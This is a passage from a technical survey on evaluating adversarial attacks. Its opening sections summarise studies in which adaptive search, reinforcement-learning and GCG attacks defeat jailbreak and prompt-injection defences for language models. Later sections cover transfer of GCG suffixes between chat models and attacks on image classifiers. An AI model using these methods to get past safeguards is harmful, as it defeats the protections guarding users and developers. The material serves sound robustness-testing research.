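Much recent work on text concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to do something its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else places instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences against these attacks. For most of them, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested with fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attacks with small budgets.

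The researchers used four families of attack:

- **Gradient:** GCG, which needs the model's weights.
- **Reinforcement learning:** a language model writes an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again. Training then adjusts this attacker model to favour whatever scored well. Each case allowed 32 sessions of five attempts, or 160 in all.
- **Search:** a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, as in the genetic attacks on images, with up to 800 queries per case.
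- **Human:** more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Reinforcement learning also uses gradients, but they come from the attacker's own model. The target supplies only outputs, so all the families except GCG are search-based in the terms used for image attacks.

A fixed set of attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The search raised the success rate to 96%. GCG succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised prompt to block jailbreaks, and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning also succeeded in every test against the defences Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

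For defences that work alongside any language model, the result also depended on the model. The next table gives success rates for prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars:

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
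| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, yet the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A tester who ran only the fixed attack could not have told a strong defence from a useless one.

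Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several independent runs would do better than one long run, much as restarts help PGD. Knowing the defence raised the search's success rate against MELON on another model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 76% to 95%.

These results don't rank the four families, because the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence. They used search and human attackers on eight defences and reinforcement learning on the other four. They used GCG only on RPO, one of those four, so no defence was tested with both GCG and search. RPO provides the only direct comparison between gradients and reinforcement learning, and their results differed by two points, with very different budgets. If GCG ran with its original settings, it made 1,600 times as many evaluations as reinforcement learning made attempts,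 although that count leaves out the compute used to run and train the attacker model.

The comparison between people and the search is closer but still uneven, because a scenario counted as a human success if anyone managed it, while the search had one run. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants together succeeded in 100%. Three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

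Success is also harder to measure than with images, where anyone can check whether the label is wrong. In one experiment, the reinforcement-learning attacker got high scores by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Several attacks on the same task

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, compared several families on the same prompt-injection task. Their own attack, AutoInject, uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model, with at most 260 queries per case. They tested two open models with about four billion parameters each and describe the attacks' query budgets as equivalent:

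| Attack | Kind | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Fixed text | 11.20% | 6.70% |
| GCG | Gradient and search | 23.00% | 20.20% |
| Random changes, keeping the best | Search | 30.00% | 26.25% |
| TAP | Tree search | 36.60% | Not reported |
| Evolutionary search | Search | 40.00% | 35.00% |
| AutoInject | Reinforcement learning | 42.50% | 35.00% |

GCG came last among the optimised attacks, but this is weak evidence against gradient-based attacks because Chen, Zhang and Tramèr took the GCG and TAP figures from an earlier thesis instead of running those attacks themselves. Also, 260 evaluations would cover only about half of one standard GCG step, so a fair comparison depends on how the researchers convert GCG's passes into queries.

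GCG's loss also fits this task poorly. It measures how likely the model is to start its answer in a certain way, but a prompt injection succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with the right details. Cross-entropy caused a similar problem on some image networks, where changing the loss made the same attack far stronger.

When an attack uses only the model's outputs, nearly all early attempts fail, and a record of failures doesn't show which attempt came closest. Decision-based attacks on images avoid this problem by starting from an image that the model already misclassifies. AutoInject instead uses another language model to estimate which of two attempts is more likely to succeed, and takes the resulting probability as a score.

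To see what each part contributed, the researchers removed the training, the comparison model, or both. They ran this test on AgentDojo's banking tasks:

| Version of AutoInject | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| No training | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| No comparison model | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| Neither | 90.51% | 17.36% |

Writing many attempts and keeping the best works almost as well as the full attack on the easier target, and the methods differ much in how well they work only on the harder one.

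Evolutionary search reached 13.9% on GPT-5-nano in the same tasks, far below AutoInject's 36.57%. The code for the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* wasn't public, so Chen, Zhang and Tramèr wrote their own. Their search did worse than a version of AutoInject without its two main parts, which suggests it may understate what evolutionary search can do.

The two studies' results differ even more for MetaSecAlign. AutoInject succeeded in 21.88% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 96% for the search by Nasr and colleagues. But Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject on only the hardest AgentDojo tasks and allowed 260 queries instead of 800. The attacker in Nasr and colleagues' study could also read the target's full output. Given these differences, the gap doesn't show that search is stronger than reinforcement learning.

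## Do attacks made on one model work on another?

GCG and PGD both need the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't have them can try adversarial examples built on a surrogate model. This kind of transfer attack can work because models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes.

The transfer rate is the share of altered inputs that fool the target, but studies differ in which inputs they count. Suppose a tester alters 1,000 images, 800 of which the target classified correctly before the attack. Of those 800, 600 now fool the surrogate, and 120 of the 600 also fool the target. The target still gets the other 200 images wrong. The same test can then produce three figures:

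| What the tester reports | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target's error rate on all the altered images | 320 / 1,000 | 32% |
| Share of images the target first got right and now gets wrong | 120 / 800 | 15% |
| Share of examples that fooled the surrogate and also fool the target | 120 / 600 | 20% |

The 32% includes 200 mistakes that the target makes without any attack. The 15% measures the harm the attack does. The 20% measures only transfer, because it leaves out images on which the attack had already failed. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, found that evaluations generally start from correctly labelled images.

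### Why the gradients have to line up

The success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the surrogate's gradient matches the target's, as Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) showed in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* Let g be the gradient of the target's loss. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves the input a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If the target's loss is linear over that distance, it rises by

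Δ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. As with gradients estimated from queries, the cosine is the fraction of a direct attack's progress that the transfer attack achieves.

Take an input with two values, a target with the gradient (4, 3) and a budget of 0.5. Suppose the target's loss has to rise by 2 before the label changes:

| Gradient the attacker follows | Change to the input | Cosine | Rise in the target's loss |
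|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own, (4, 3) | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| Surrogate A, (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.96 | 2.4 |
| Surrogate B, (4, −3) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| Surrogate C, (−3, 4) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Only surrogate A produces an example that transfers. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient's components, and surrogate A's signs match the target's, so it would do exactly as well as the target's own gradient. Surrogate B has one sign wrong, so its attack would make only (4 − 3)/(4 + 3), or a seventh, as much progress as the direct attack.

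Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900. The closer a surrogate's gradients were to the target's, the more its attacks resembled direct attacks on the target, both in the changes they made to the images and in their success rates. Attacks made on simple, strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average than those made on complex ones, apparently because the simple surrogates' loss is smoother and depends less on the particular training images. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the images worked about as well.

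The largest neural networks tested had two hidden layers of 50 units, so the advantage of simple surrogates may not hold for large image classifiers. The theory is also of limited use to an attacker choosing a surrogate, because the attacker can't measure the cosine without the target's gradient.

The experiments also included random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no gradient. Transfer attacks fooled them with small changes to the input. For example, one tree tested whether a pixel value exceeded 0.002, and the attack changed the result by raising the value from 0 to 0.028. Forests that detect Android malware were much more resistant, because the attack could change only a few features and seldom affected every tree.

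In the linear approximation, a transfer attack can never do better than a direct one. But real loss functions are curved, and a smooth surrogate may lead the attacker to a point that the target's own gradient would miss. Attackers used this to break the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence by building their examples on a copy of the model that averaged the layers' scores.

### Why more steps can make transfer worse

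The surrogate's gradient is a rough estimate of the target's, like the estimates SPSA computes from queries. SPSA's errors are random and tend to cancel over many steps, but the surrogate's error may be the same at every step. A long attack can therefore overfit to the surrogate, making changes that raise the surrogate's loss but have no effect on the target.

*RobustBlack* tried longer attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, using an undefended WideResNet as the surrogate. The table gives the success rates of Admix, an attack that blends other images into the input when it computes gradients:

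| Target | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 98.28% | 98.90% | 99.43% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 15.01% | 15.24% | 16.22% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 5.12% | 4.53% | 4.43% |

Swin-L, a large transformer, was the only network on which Admix got worse with extra steps, and the drop was slight. MI-FGSM, a simpler attack, still improved on the same network, from 3.43% to 3.61%, so overfitting doesn't always outweigh the benefit of extra steps.

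MI-FGSM adds momentum to the repeated gradient steps. At each step it computes

gₜ = μ · gₜ₋₁ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

and moves the image by a fixed amount in the direction of sign(gₜ). With μ = 1, the value in *RobustBlack*, every earlier gradient counts as much as the latest one. A direction that raises the loss at only one point along the path then has little influence.

Varying the input has a similar purpose. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image about half the time before computing the gradient, which favours changes that don't depend on the exact position of each pixel. VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from nearby images, and TI-FGSM blurs the gradient.

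An attacker can also average the gradients of several surrogates. Suppose k surrogates have gradients of equal length, each with a cosine of c to the target's gradient, and their errors are independent. The average then has a cosine of

c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/k)

With c = 0.3, using ten surrogates raises the cosine from 0.30 to 0.71. Real networks share some of their errors, so the gain will usually be smaller. Even retrained copies of one network can differ enough for using several to help, as the attacks on the file-type detector Magika showed.

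Two other methods make many surrogates from one. GHOST randomly rescales the network's skip connections at each step, and LGV saves 40 sets of weights while training the network further at a high learning rate. *RobustBlack* compared these methods on an undefended ResNet-50 at 4/255, with an undefended WideResNet as the surrogate:

| Attack | Added to momentum | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TI-FGSM | Blurred gradients, varied inputs | 43.59% |
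| MI-FGSM | Nothing | 57.77% |
| GHOST | Random variants of the surrogate | 64.53% |
| VMI-FGSM | Gradients from nearby images | 66.79% |
| DI-FGSM | Varied inputs | 71.31% |
| LGV | Weights from further training | 90.11% |

Every attack in the table uses momentum, so these figures don't show how much momentum helps. The attacks also used different amounts of computation. VMI-FGSM made 60 model calls per image and MI-FGSM made 10, while LGV needed five extra rounds of training beforehand.

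### Do perturbations found by search transfer?

To compare the two kinds of attack fairly, a tester would use gradients and search separately to build perturbations on the same surrogate, then try both sets on the same targets. Such a comparison is hard to find. *RobustBlack* includes Square Attack but runs it directly on the target.

Search-based attacks may transfer worse than gradient-based ones. Demontis and colleagues point out that examples the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence tend to transfer better than those just past its decision boundary. Square Attack stops as soon as the label changes, and HopSkipJump is designed to end near the boundary. However, any such disadvantage comes from where the attacks stop, and it also applies to FAB, which uses gradients. A search that kept raising the loss might transfer much better.

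When Croce and Hein moved adversarial examples from JEM-0 to JEM-10, two versions of the JEM classifier, the share of images misclassified fell by 23% with Square Attack and by only 5% with Auto-PGD. The two versions are so closely related that this is weak evidence about transfer between separately trained networks.

### Matching the surrogate to the target

Adversarial training greatly reduces transfer from ordinary surrogates. In *RobustBlack*, none of the transfer attacks in the last table succeeded on more than 3% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50. *RobustBlack* also tested eight other robust networks, including several of the strongest on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. No pure transfer attack succeeded on more than 1.2% of images against the strongest network, Swin-L.

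One highly ranked defence, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, was easier to fool with transferred attacks than similarly ranked defences. MI-FGSM succeeded on 2.03% of images against it, compared with 0.56% against Swin-L. AutoAttack's success rates against the two were about equal, at 25.48% and 25.98%. The researchers suggest this is because undefended surrogates resemble the ordinary network in the defence.

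An attacker can use robust networks too. *RobustBlack* repeated the attacks with a robust WideResNet as the surrogate. It also tested BASES, an attack that combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights according to the target's responses. BASES used ten undefended surrogates in one run and two robust ones in the other:

| Target | MI-FGSM, undefended surrogate | MI-FGSM, robust surrogate | BASES, undefended surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates |
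|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 51.62% | 15.96% | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.98% | 12.44% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L, robust | 0.60% | 9.67% | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| Robust and ordinary networks combined | 2.00% | 7.59% | 4.77% | 11.77% |
| Swin-L, robust | 0.51% | 8.94% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Switching to robust surrogates made the attacks far more successful on robust targets but far less successful on the undefended one. Across all the attacks, the average success rate on robust targets rose by about 6.5 percentage points. Consistent with the linear theory, the robust targets' gradients on 1,000 images were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of undefended ones, even when the architectures differed.

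Starting from the robust surrogate raised LGV's success rate on Swin-L only from 1.10% to 1.57%. The reason supports the same explanation: LGV's further training had reduced the surrogate's robust accuracy to 0%, while GHOST's variants of the same network kept about 52%. LGV's examples still fooled the undefended ResNet-50 81.34% of the time.

BASES may have had an extra advantage on some targets because one of its robust surrogates was Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L trained by the same team with a similar method. An attacker facing an unknown defence might not have a surrogate so similar to its target.

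### What a failed transfer attack leaves open

A low transfer rate can make a model look more robust than it is. On the robust ResNet-18, ten transfer attacks built on an undefended surrogate succeeded on between 0.86% and 2.27% of images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 50.53%. With the robust surrogate, the best transfer attack succeeded on 14.4%.

A tester who relied on how well the ten attacks transferred would also have picked the weaker robust network. All ten succeeded less often on ResNet-18 than on a robust ResNet-50, although AutoAttack had succeeded on more images against ResNet-18.

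The linear formula shows why a model can survive a transfer attack without being robust. With a budget of 0.5, a transfer attack raises the loss by 0.7 on a target whose gradient has length 5 if the cosine is 0.28, and by the same amount on a target whose gradient has length 1.4 if the cosine is 1. A direct attack would raise the loss by 2.5 on the first target and by 0.7 on the second. If each needs a rise of 2 to change its label, both survive the transfer attack, but only the second would survive the direct one. A transfer attack from a poor surrogate can therefore miss almost any amount of weakness, as happened with the high-level guided denoiser.

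### Adding queries to a transferred attack

An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to give up when a transferred example fails. A simple hybrid attack works like this:

1. Build an adversarial example on one or more surrogates.
2. Submit it to the target, and stop if the label is wrong.
3. Otherwise, use it as the starting point for a search-based attack.

A transferred example may fool the target model on the first query. If 60% of them did and the rest needed another 100 queries each, the average would be 41 queries per image, compared with 100 if every image needed a full search.

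An attacker can also use a surrogate to choose which directions to search. By the earlier formula for random directions, estimating the gradient at an ImageNet photograph to a cosine of 0.3 takes nearly 30,000 queries. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's provides an equally good estimate without any queries. A cosine of 0.1 saves about 3,000 queries, but only for a single step, because the surrogate's errors may not cancel over later steps.

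Suya and colleagues describe other hybrids that use the target's answers to improve the surrogates, either by training them further or by changing how much each one counts in an ensemble. They also show that surrogates can change which attack looks better. When they added surrogates to a query-based attack that had looked weak in another paper, that paper's claim to have a better attack no longer held.

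BASES uses queries only to reweight its surrogates, so it can't find a direction that they don't provide. With undefended surrogates, it succeeded on 2.83% of images against *RobustBlack*'s adversarially trained ResNet-50. TREMBA, which learns a small set of patterns from surrogates and uses NES to search among them, succeeded on 3.56%. Both are far below the 16.06% for Square Attack, which used no surrogate and at most 1,000 queries. With four times as much computation, BASES did no better, at 2.56%, and TREMBA rose only to 5.24%.

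With robust surrogates, BASES overtook Square Attack on Swin-L, the strongest target, reaching 12.55% compared with 8.65%. MI-FGSM, which made no queries to the target while building its examples, also did slightly better than Square Attack, at 8.94%. On the robust ResNet-18, Square Attack still did best, at 20.58%.

### Transfer between language models

The best-known claim about transfer between language models comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the 2023 paper that introduced GCG. It reported "reliable transfer" of GCG suffixes to a wide range of chat models. Suffixes built only on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models.

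One of that paper's measures of success counts a request as broken if any of several suffixes works, which makes transfer look more reliable than it is for a single suffix. If five suffixes each worked on a given request 20% of the time, independently, at least one would work 67% of the time. The measure is reasonable for an attacker who can make several attempts, but it doesn't show how well each suffix transfers.

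In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) re-tested the claim on 13 open models. They built three suffixes on each of three groups of models from the original study. They measured a suffix's effect as the increase in the share of harmful requests that a model answered, and counted any decrease as zero. Subtracting the share without the suffix matters because some models answer harmful requests without one. Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32% of such requests in one benchmark.

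The suffixes transferred inconsistently. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Developers had trained these three with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer. Meade and colleagues reproduced the original transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They treat both results cautiously because OpenAI may have changed the models or added filters.

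Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. But some suffixes failed on the models used to build them. When Meade and colleagues built three suffixes on both models together, two got no harmful answers from either. Such failures come from the optimisation, so they don't show how well a successful suffix would transfer.

Meade and colleagues' re-test shows that an attacker can't count on a GCG suffix working on another model. They also conclude that models trained with preference optimisation are extremely hard to jailbreak, even by GCG attacks aimed directly at them, but their evidence is too narrow to support this. The original GCG study reported 84% success on new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, although it judged success differently.

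Later work supports this more limited conclusion. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the model, the request and the suffix. When they mapped which suffixes transferred, they left out requests that a model would answer without a suffix. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than the other way round. In the linear theory, swapping the surrogate and the target leaves the cosine unchanged, so this difference would have to come from the targets' sensitivity. Token swaps are too large for the theory to apply exactly, but the result fits its prediction because Qwen was easier to jailbreak.

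## What does a fair comparison of attacks require?

GCG suffixes appeared to transfer better when researchers counted an attack on a request as successful if any of several suffixes worked. Counting rules like this affect most comparisons between attacks, and the right rule depends on the purpose of the comparison.

People who design a new attack usually want to know whether it is more efficient than older ones. That comparison is fair only if every attack has the same access to the model, the same perturbation budget and the same amount of computation. When testing a defence, however, the aim is to find out how robust the network is, so every adversarial example within the threat model counts, whatever kind of attack found it and however long that took. Square Attack's limit of a million queries per image on Madry and colleagues' MNIST network would have been unfair in an efficiency comparison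 with a short run of PGD, but it was appropriate for testing the network's robustness.

### Equal computation

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare gradient-based attacks under equal limits. Papers that introduce attacks tend to use different networks, different code and different amounts of computation, so each new attack can appear to beat the last. AttackBench puts a wrapper around the network that counts forward and backward passes and halts the attack after a total of 2,000 on an image. An attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per step gets 1,000 steps. If an attack restarts or searches for its own settings, those passes count toward the same 2,000. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example from the run, in case the attack's own code returns a worse one.

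The researchers tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, then tested 35 of them on four ImageNet networks. One network for each dataset was undefended. The CIFAR-10 networks also included one trained for provable robustness and one by Xiao and colleagues that masks its gradients.

AttackBench scores an attack by the smallest successful change it finds for each image. Attacks such as PGD work within a fixed budget, so AttackBench runs them at a series of budgets to find the smallest one that works. The result is a curve of robust accuracy against ε. If A is the area under this curve up to a budget ε₀, and ρ is the network's accuracy without an attack, the score is

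optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

Here A* is the area for an imaginary attack that uses the smallest change any of the tested attacks found for each image. The budget ε₀ is the smallest at which this combined attack succeeds on every image. An attack that matches this combined attack scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0. The final score is the average over all the networks.

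Take four images that a network classifies correctly, and two attacks that find these smallest changes, in units of 1/255. The area is then the average change, with any change above ε₀ counted as ε₀:

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 | 0.50 |
| Best of both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

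At a budget of 3/255, attack B looks stronger because it leaves 25% accuracy, while attack A leaves 50%. At 2/255, attack A still leaves 50%, but attack B finds no adversarial examples. Attack A has the better optimality score because it performs better across the range of budgets as a whole. A tester who cares about only one budget should use the results at that budget instead.

The score measures how close an attack comes to the best known result, so if all the attacks miss the same adversarial examples, they can still score well. It also depends heavily on the hardest image. If the example had a fifth image that both attacks could break only with a change of 40/255, ε₀ would rise from 4/255 to 40/255 and attack B's optimality from 0.50 to 0.98, although attack B would be no better on the other four images. Small gaps near the top of the ranking may therefore hide larger differences at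 the budgets people use.

The table gives the three highest-scoring attacks for the two most common norms:

| Place | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2% | DDN, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| 2 | Auto-PGD, 97.5% | PDPGD, 98.2% | Auto-PGD, 92.9% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 98.1% |
| 3 | BIM, 94.6% | FMN, 98.2% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 92.2% | BIM, 97.3% |

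DDN, FMN and PDPGD search for the smallest successful change. BIM is an older form of PGD that starts at the original image instead of a random point.

Auto-PGD does well here even though Croce and Hein designed it for fixed budgets. Plain PGD scored 93.2% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, about four points lower than Auto-PGD, which counts against Doldo and colleagues' finding that plain PGD is the stronger attack. But Auto-PGD took 712 seconds and PGD took 282, even though Auto-PGD made fewer passes, so an equal limit on passes doesn't guarantee equal running time.

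Cinà and colleagues also looked for what the best attacks have in common. None of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-scoring ones set the length of each step independently of the gradient's length. This fits Doldo and colleagues' observation that fixed steps can make PGD cycle. But the attacks differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the ranking how much either feature helps.

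### Same attack, different code

Some of the largest differences in AttackBench are between versions of the same attack. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. The toolbox starts each run from five random points by default, and the original code uses one. The extra starts used up the passes before the attack had tried small budgets.

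On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original Auto-PGD code did much worse than the version in a library called AdvLib, scoring 39.1% against 97.0%. The original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. If the loss explains the gap, a researcher comparing a new attack with Auto-PGD could have made the new attack look strong or weak just by choosing a different library.

Other implementations wasted part of their budget on unnecessary backward passes. FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack both need the gradient of the difference between two logits, which takes one backward pass. Some code computes the gradient of each logit separately and subtracts one from the other, which takes two.

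The boundary-following attack by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues did very well in its designers' tests but came last in AttackBench under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, with a score of 32%. That result is little evidence against the method, because the implementations had faults. The version in the Foolbox library found an adversarial example for only 42.9% of images even with no limit on the size of the change, when a working attack should reach 100%. The designers' own code crashed if any image in a batch wasn't already misclassified at the start. Cinà and colleagues also ran every attack with its default settings, except that they adjusted Carlini and Wagner's attack to fit within the benchmark's limit. AttackBench therefore ranks attacks as a user would find them in each library, and the same algorithms can perform very differently.

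### Equal knowledge

An attacker with surrogate models can save queries, so a comparison between two attacks is unfair if only one uses them. Suya and colleagues give the example of ODS-RGF, which uses surrogates to choose which directions to query. Its designers found that it needed far fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates and ran it only on the images for which a transferred example had failed:

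| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogates, then Square Attack | Yes | 100% | 117 |

Square Attack, the older method, needed less than a tenth of the queries that ODS-RGF did when both had the same knowledge. Most of the reduction must come from images that needed no search. If the images that did need one were of average difficulty for Square Attack, they made up only about 5% of the total.

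A comparison can also omit an attack because it was designed for an attacker who has less information. Many commercial services return scores only for the most likely classes. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a model that returns only the top class's score, and it clearly beat the existing NES attack for that setting. But SignFlip, a decision-based attack that ignores scores, mostly beat both. An attack that needs more information should at least outperform attacks that need less.

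Even when attackers have the same knowledge, the number of iterations can be a poor measure of effort. Suya and colleagues compared two extensions of MI-FGSM, called MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM, on targeted transfer attacks against a DenseNet-201 network. MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind after 100 iterations each, but it was nearly twice as fast per iteration, so it did better when each attack had 30 minutes per batch. MIDI-FGSM's success rate was below 20% early on and nearly 80% after a long enough run.

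Suya and colleagues therefore recommend giving attacks equal running time, though they accept that counting passes and measuring time both have limitations. Running time depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, as Auto-PGD's slow run in AttackBench suggests. Reporting both passes and seconds takes almost no extra work and lets readers see when the two measures give different results.

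They also advise against testing only in easy settings. With a generous budget, almost every transfer attack they tried reached nearly 100% success on ordinary networks, so their results barely differed. On an adversarially trained network, the best and worst attacks were about 30 points apart.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Leaving failed attempts out of a query count can reverse a ranking. Square Attack's designers ran into this when they compared it with SimBA and Bandits under an ℓ2 budget of 5. They used the Inception v3 network and up to 10,000 queries per image:

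| Measure | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Average queries, each attack's own successes | 651 | 1,100 |
| Average queries, images on which all three attacks succeeded | 647 | 352 |
| Average queries if every failure counts as 10,000 | 3,970 | 1,732 |

On the images that all three attacks broke, Square Attack needed little more than half as many queries as SimBA. SimBA looks far more efficient in the second row because Square Attack's figure of 1,100 includes many images that SimBA never broke.

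The images that all three attacks broke make up at most 64.5% of the total, because SimBA broke no more than that. If the true share was close to 64.5%, Square Attack broke another 28.4% of the images and averaged about 2,800 queries on each. SimBA failed on those images, so its average excludes them.

Comparing attacks only on the images that all of them broke also has a drawback, because it leaves out the hard images, and adding one weak attack shrinks the set for all the others. The last row of the table avoids this by counting each failure as if it used the full query limit. Square Attack then has a clear lead, but the exact figures depend on the limit and overstate the queries used by failed attacks that stopped early. A graph of success rate against the number of queries is better than any single average because it shows the failures and lets readers choose the limit.

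Average distances have the same problem, because an attack that succeeds only on fragile images will have a small average change. AttackBench therefore counts each failure as a change of ε₀.

### Networks can change places

The ranking of two defences can depend on the perturbation budget. To show this, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots each network's accuracy against the budget and, in a second curve, against the number of iterations or queries the attack uses.

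The paper compares a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples with one trained with a related method, TRADES. The TRADES network is more accurate under direct gradient-based attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. The usual summary figures do not show this reversal. At 8/255, or about 0.03, BIM left the TRADES network with 56.8% accuracy and the PGD-trained one with 48.3%. The median size of a successful change was also larger for the TRADES network, at 0.037 against 0.030.

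A budget of 0.15 is nearly five times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so this particular reversal may matter little in practice. Changing the attack has a larger effect. The next table gives accuracy at 8/255 under three attacks, and then the lowest accuracy under any of the paper's untargeted ℓ∞ attacks:

| CIFAR-10 network | FGSM | BIM | SPSA | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 60.9% | 56.8% | 64.9% | 55.8% |
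| Trained on PGD examples | 56.0% | 48.3% | 61.1% | 48.3% |
| Trained for provable robustness | 36.6% | 34.3% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Random self-ensemble | 29.0% | 23.5% | 78.7% | 23.5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 56.0% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 2.4% |

BIM, which takes more steps than FGSM, shows that the ensemble trained for diversity is less robust than the network trained on PGD examples. The two appear equally robust when FGSM is the only attack. Gradient-based attacks reduce the random self-ensemble's accuracy to 23.5%, but it would rank first by almost 14 points if SPSA were the only attack, because the noise it adds inside the network makes SPSA's estimates unreliable. The order in the last column is the best guide of the four because it uses the strongest attack found for each network. For TRADES and the ensemble trained for diversity, two of the five networks, the strongest was NATTACK,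 a search-based attack.

The attack budget, meaning the allowed size of the adversarial change, affects results even when robustness isn't a paper's main subject. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied defences that stop an attacker from reconstructing a model's training images, and found that these defences tend to make the model easier to fool. For each percentage point by which a defence lowered the success of reconstruction, robust accuracy fell by between 0.31 and 5.4 points, depending on the budget. A paper that tested only one budget could have reported any figure in that range.

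### Scoring each image by its worst result

Taking the lowest accuracy under any single attack still overstates robustness, because different attacks may break different images. Let c be 1 if the network gives the right label and 0 if it doesn't, and let a(x) be the image that attack a produces from x. The two ways of combining attacks are

lowest single result = minimum over a of [average over x of c(a(x))]

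worst case per image = average over x of [minimum over a of c(a(x))]

If an image counts as robust only when it survives every attack, the measured robust accuracy can never be higher than under the strongest single attack. It is lower whenever the strongest attack misses an image that another attack breaks. AutoAttack reports this worst case per image. AttackBench's combined attack takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image, and no single attack matched it on average across the networks.

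A defence tested with ten attacks will tend to have lower measured robustness than an equally robust one tested with two. Anyone ranking defences should therefore run the same minimum set of attacks on each, then add whichever attacks work best on that defence. If a defence uses randomness, they should also re-run each saved example many times, as Du and colleagues did with DiffPure.

This kind of scoring suits a robustness test, but it doesn't show which attacks broke which images. A paper about a new attack should report each attack's results separately, along with the number of images that only the new attack broke.

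### Tuning, stopping and luck

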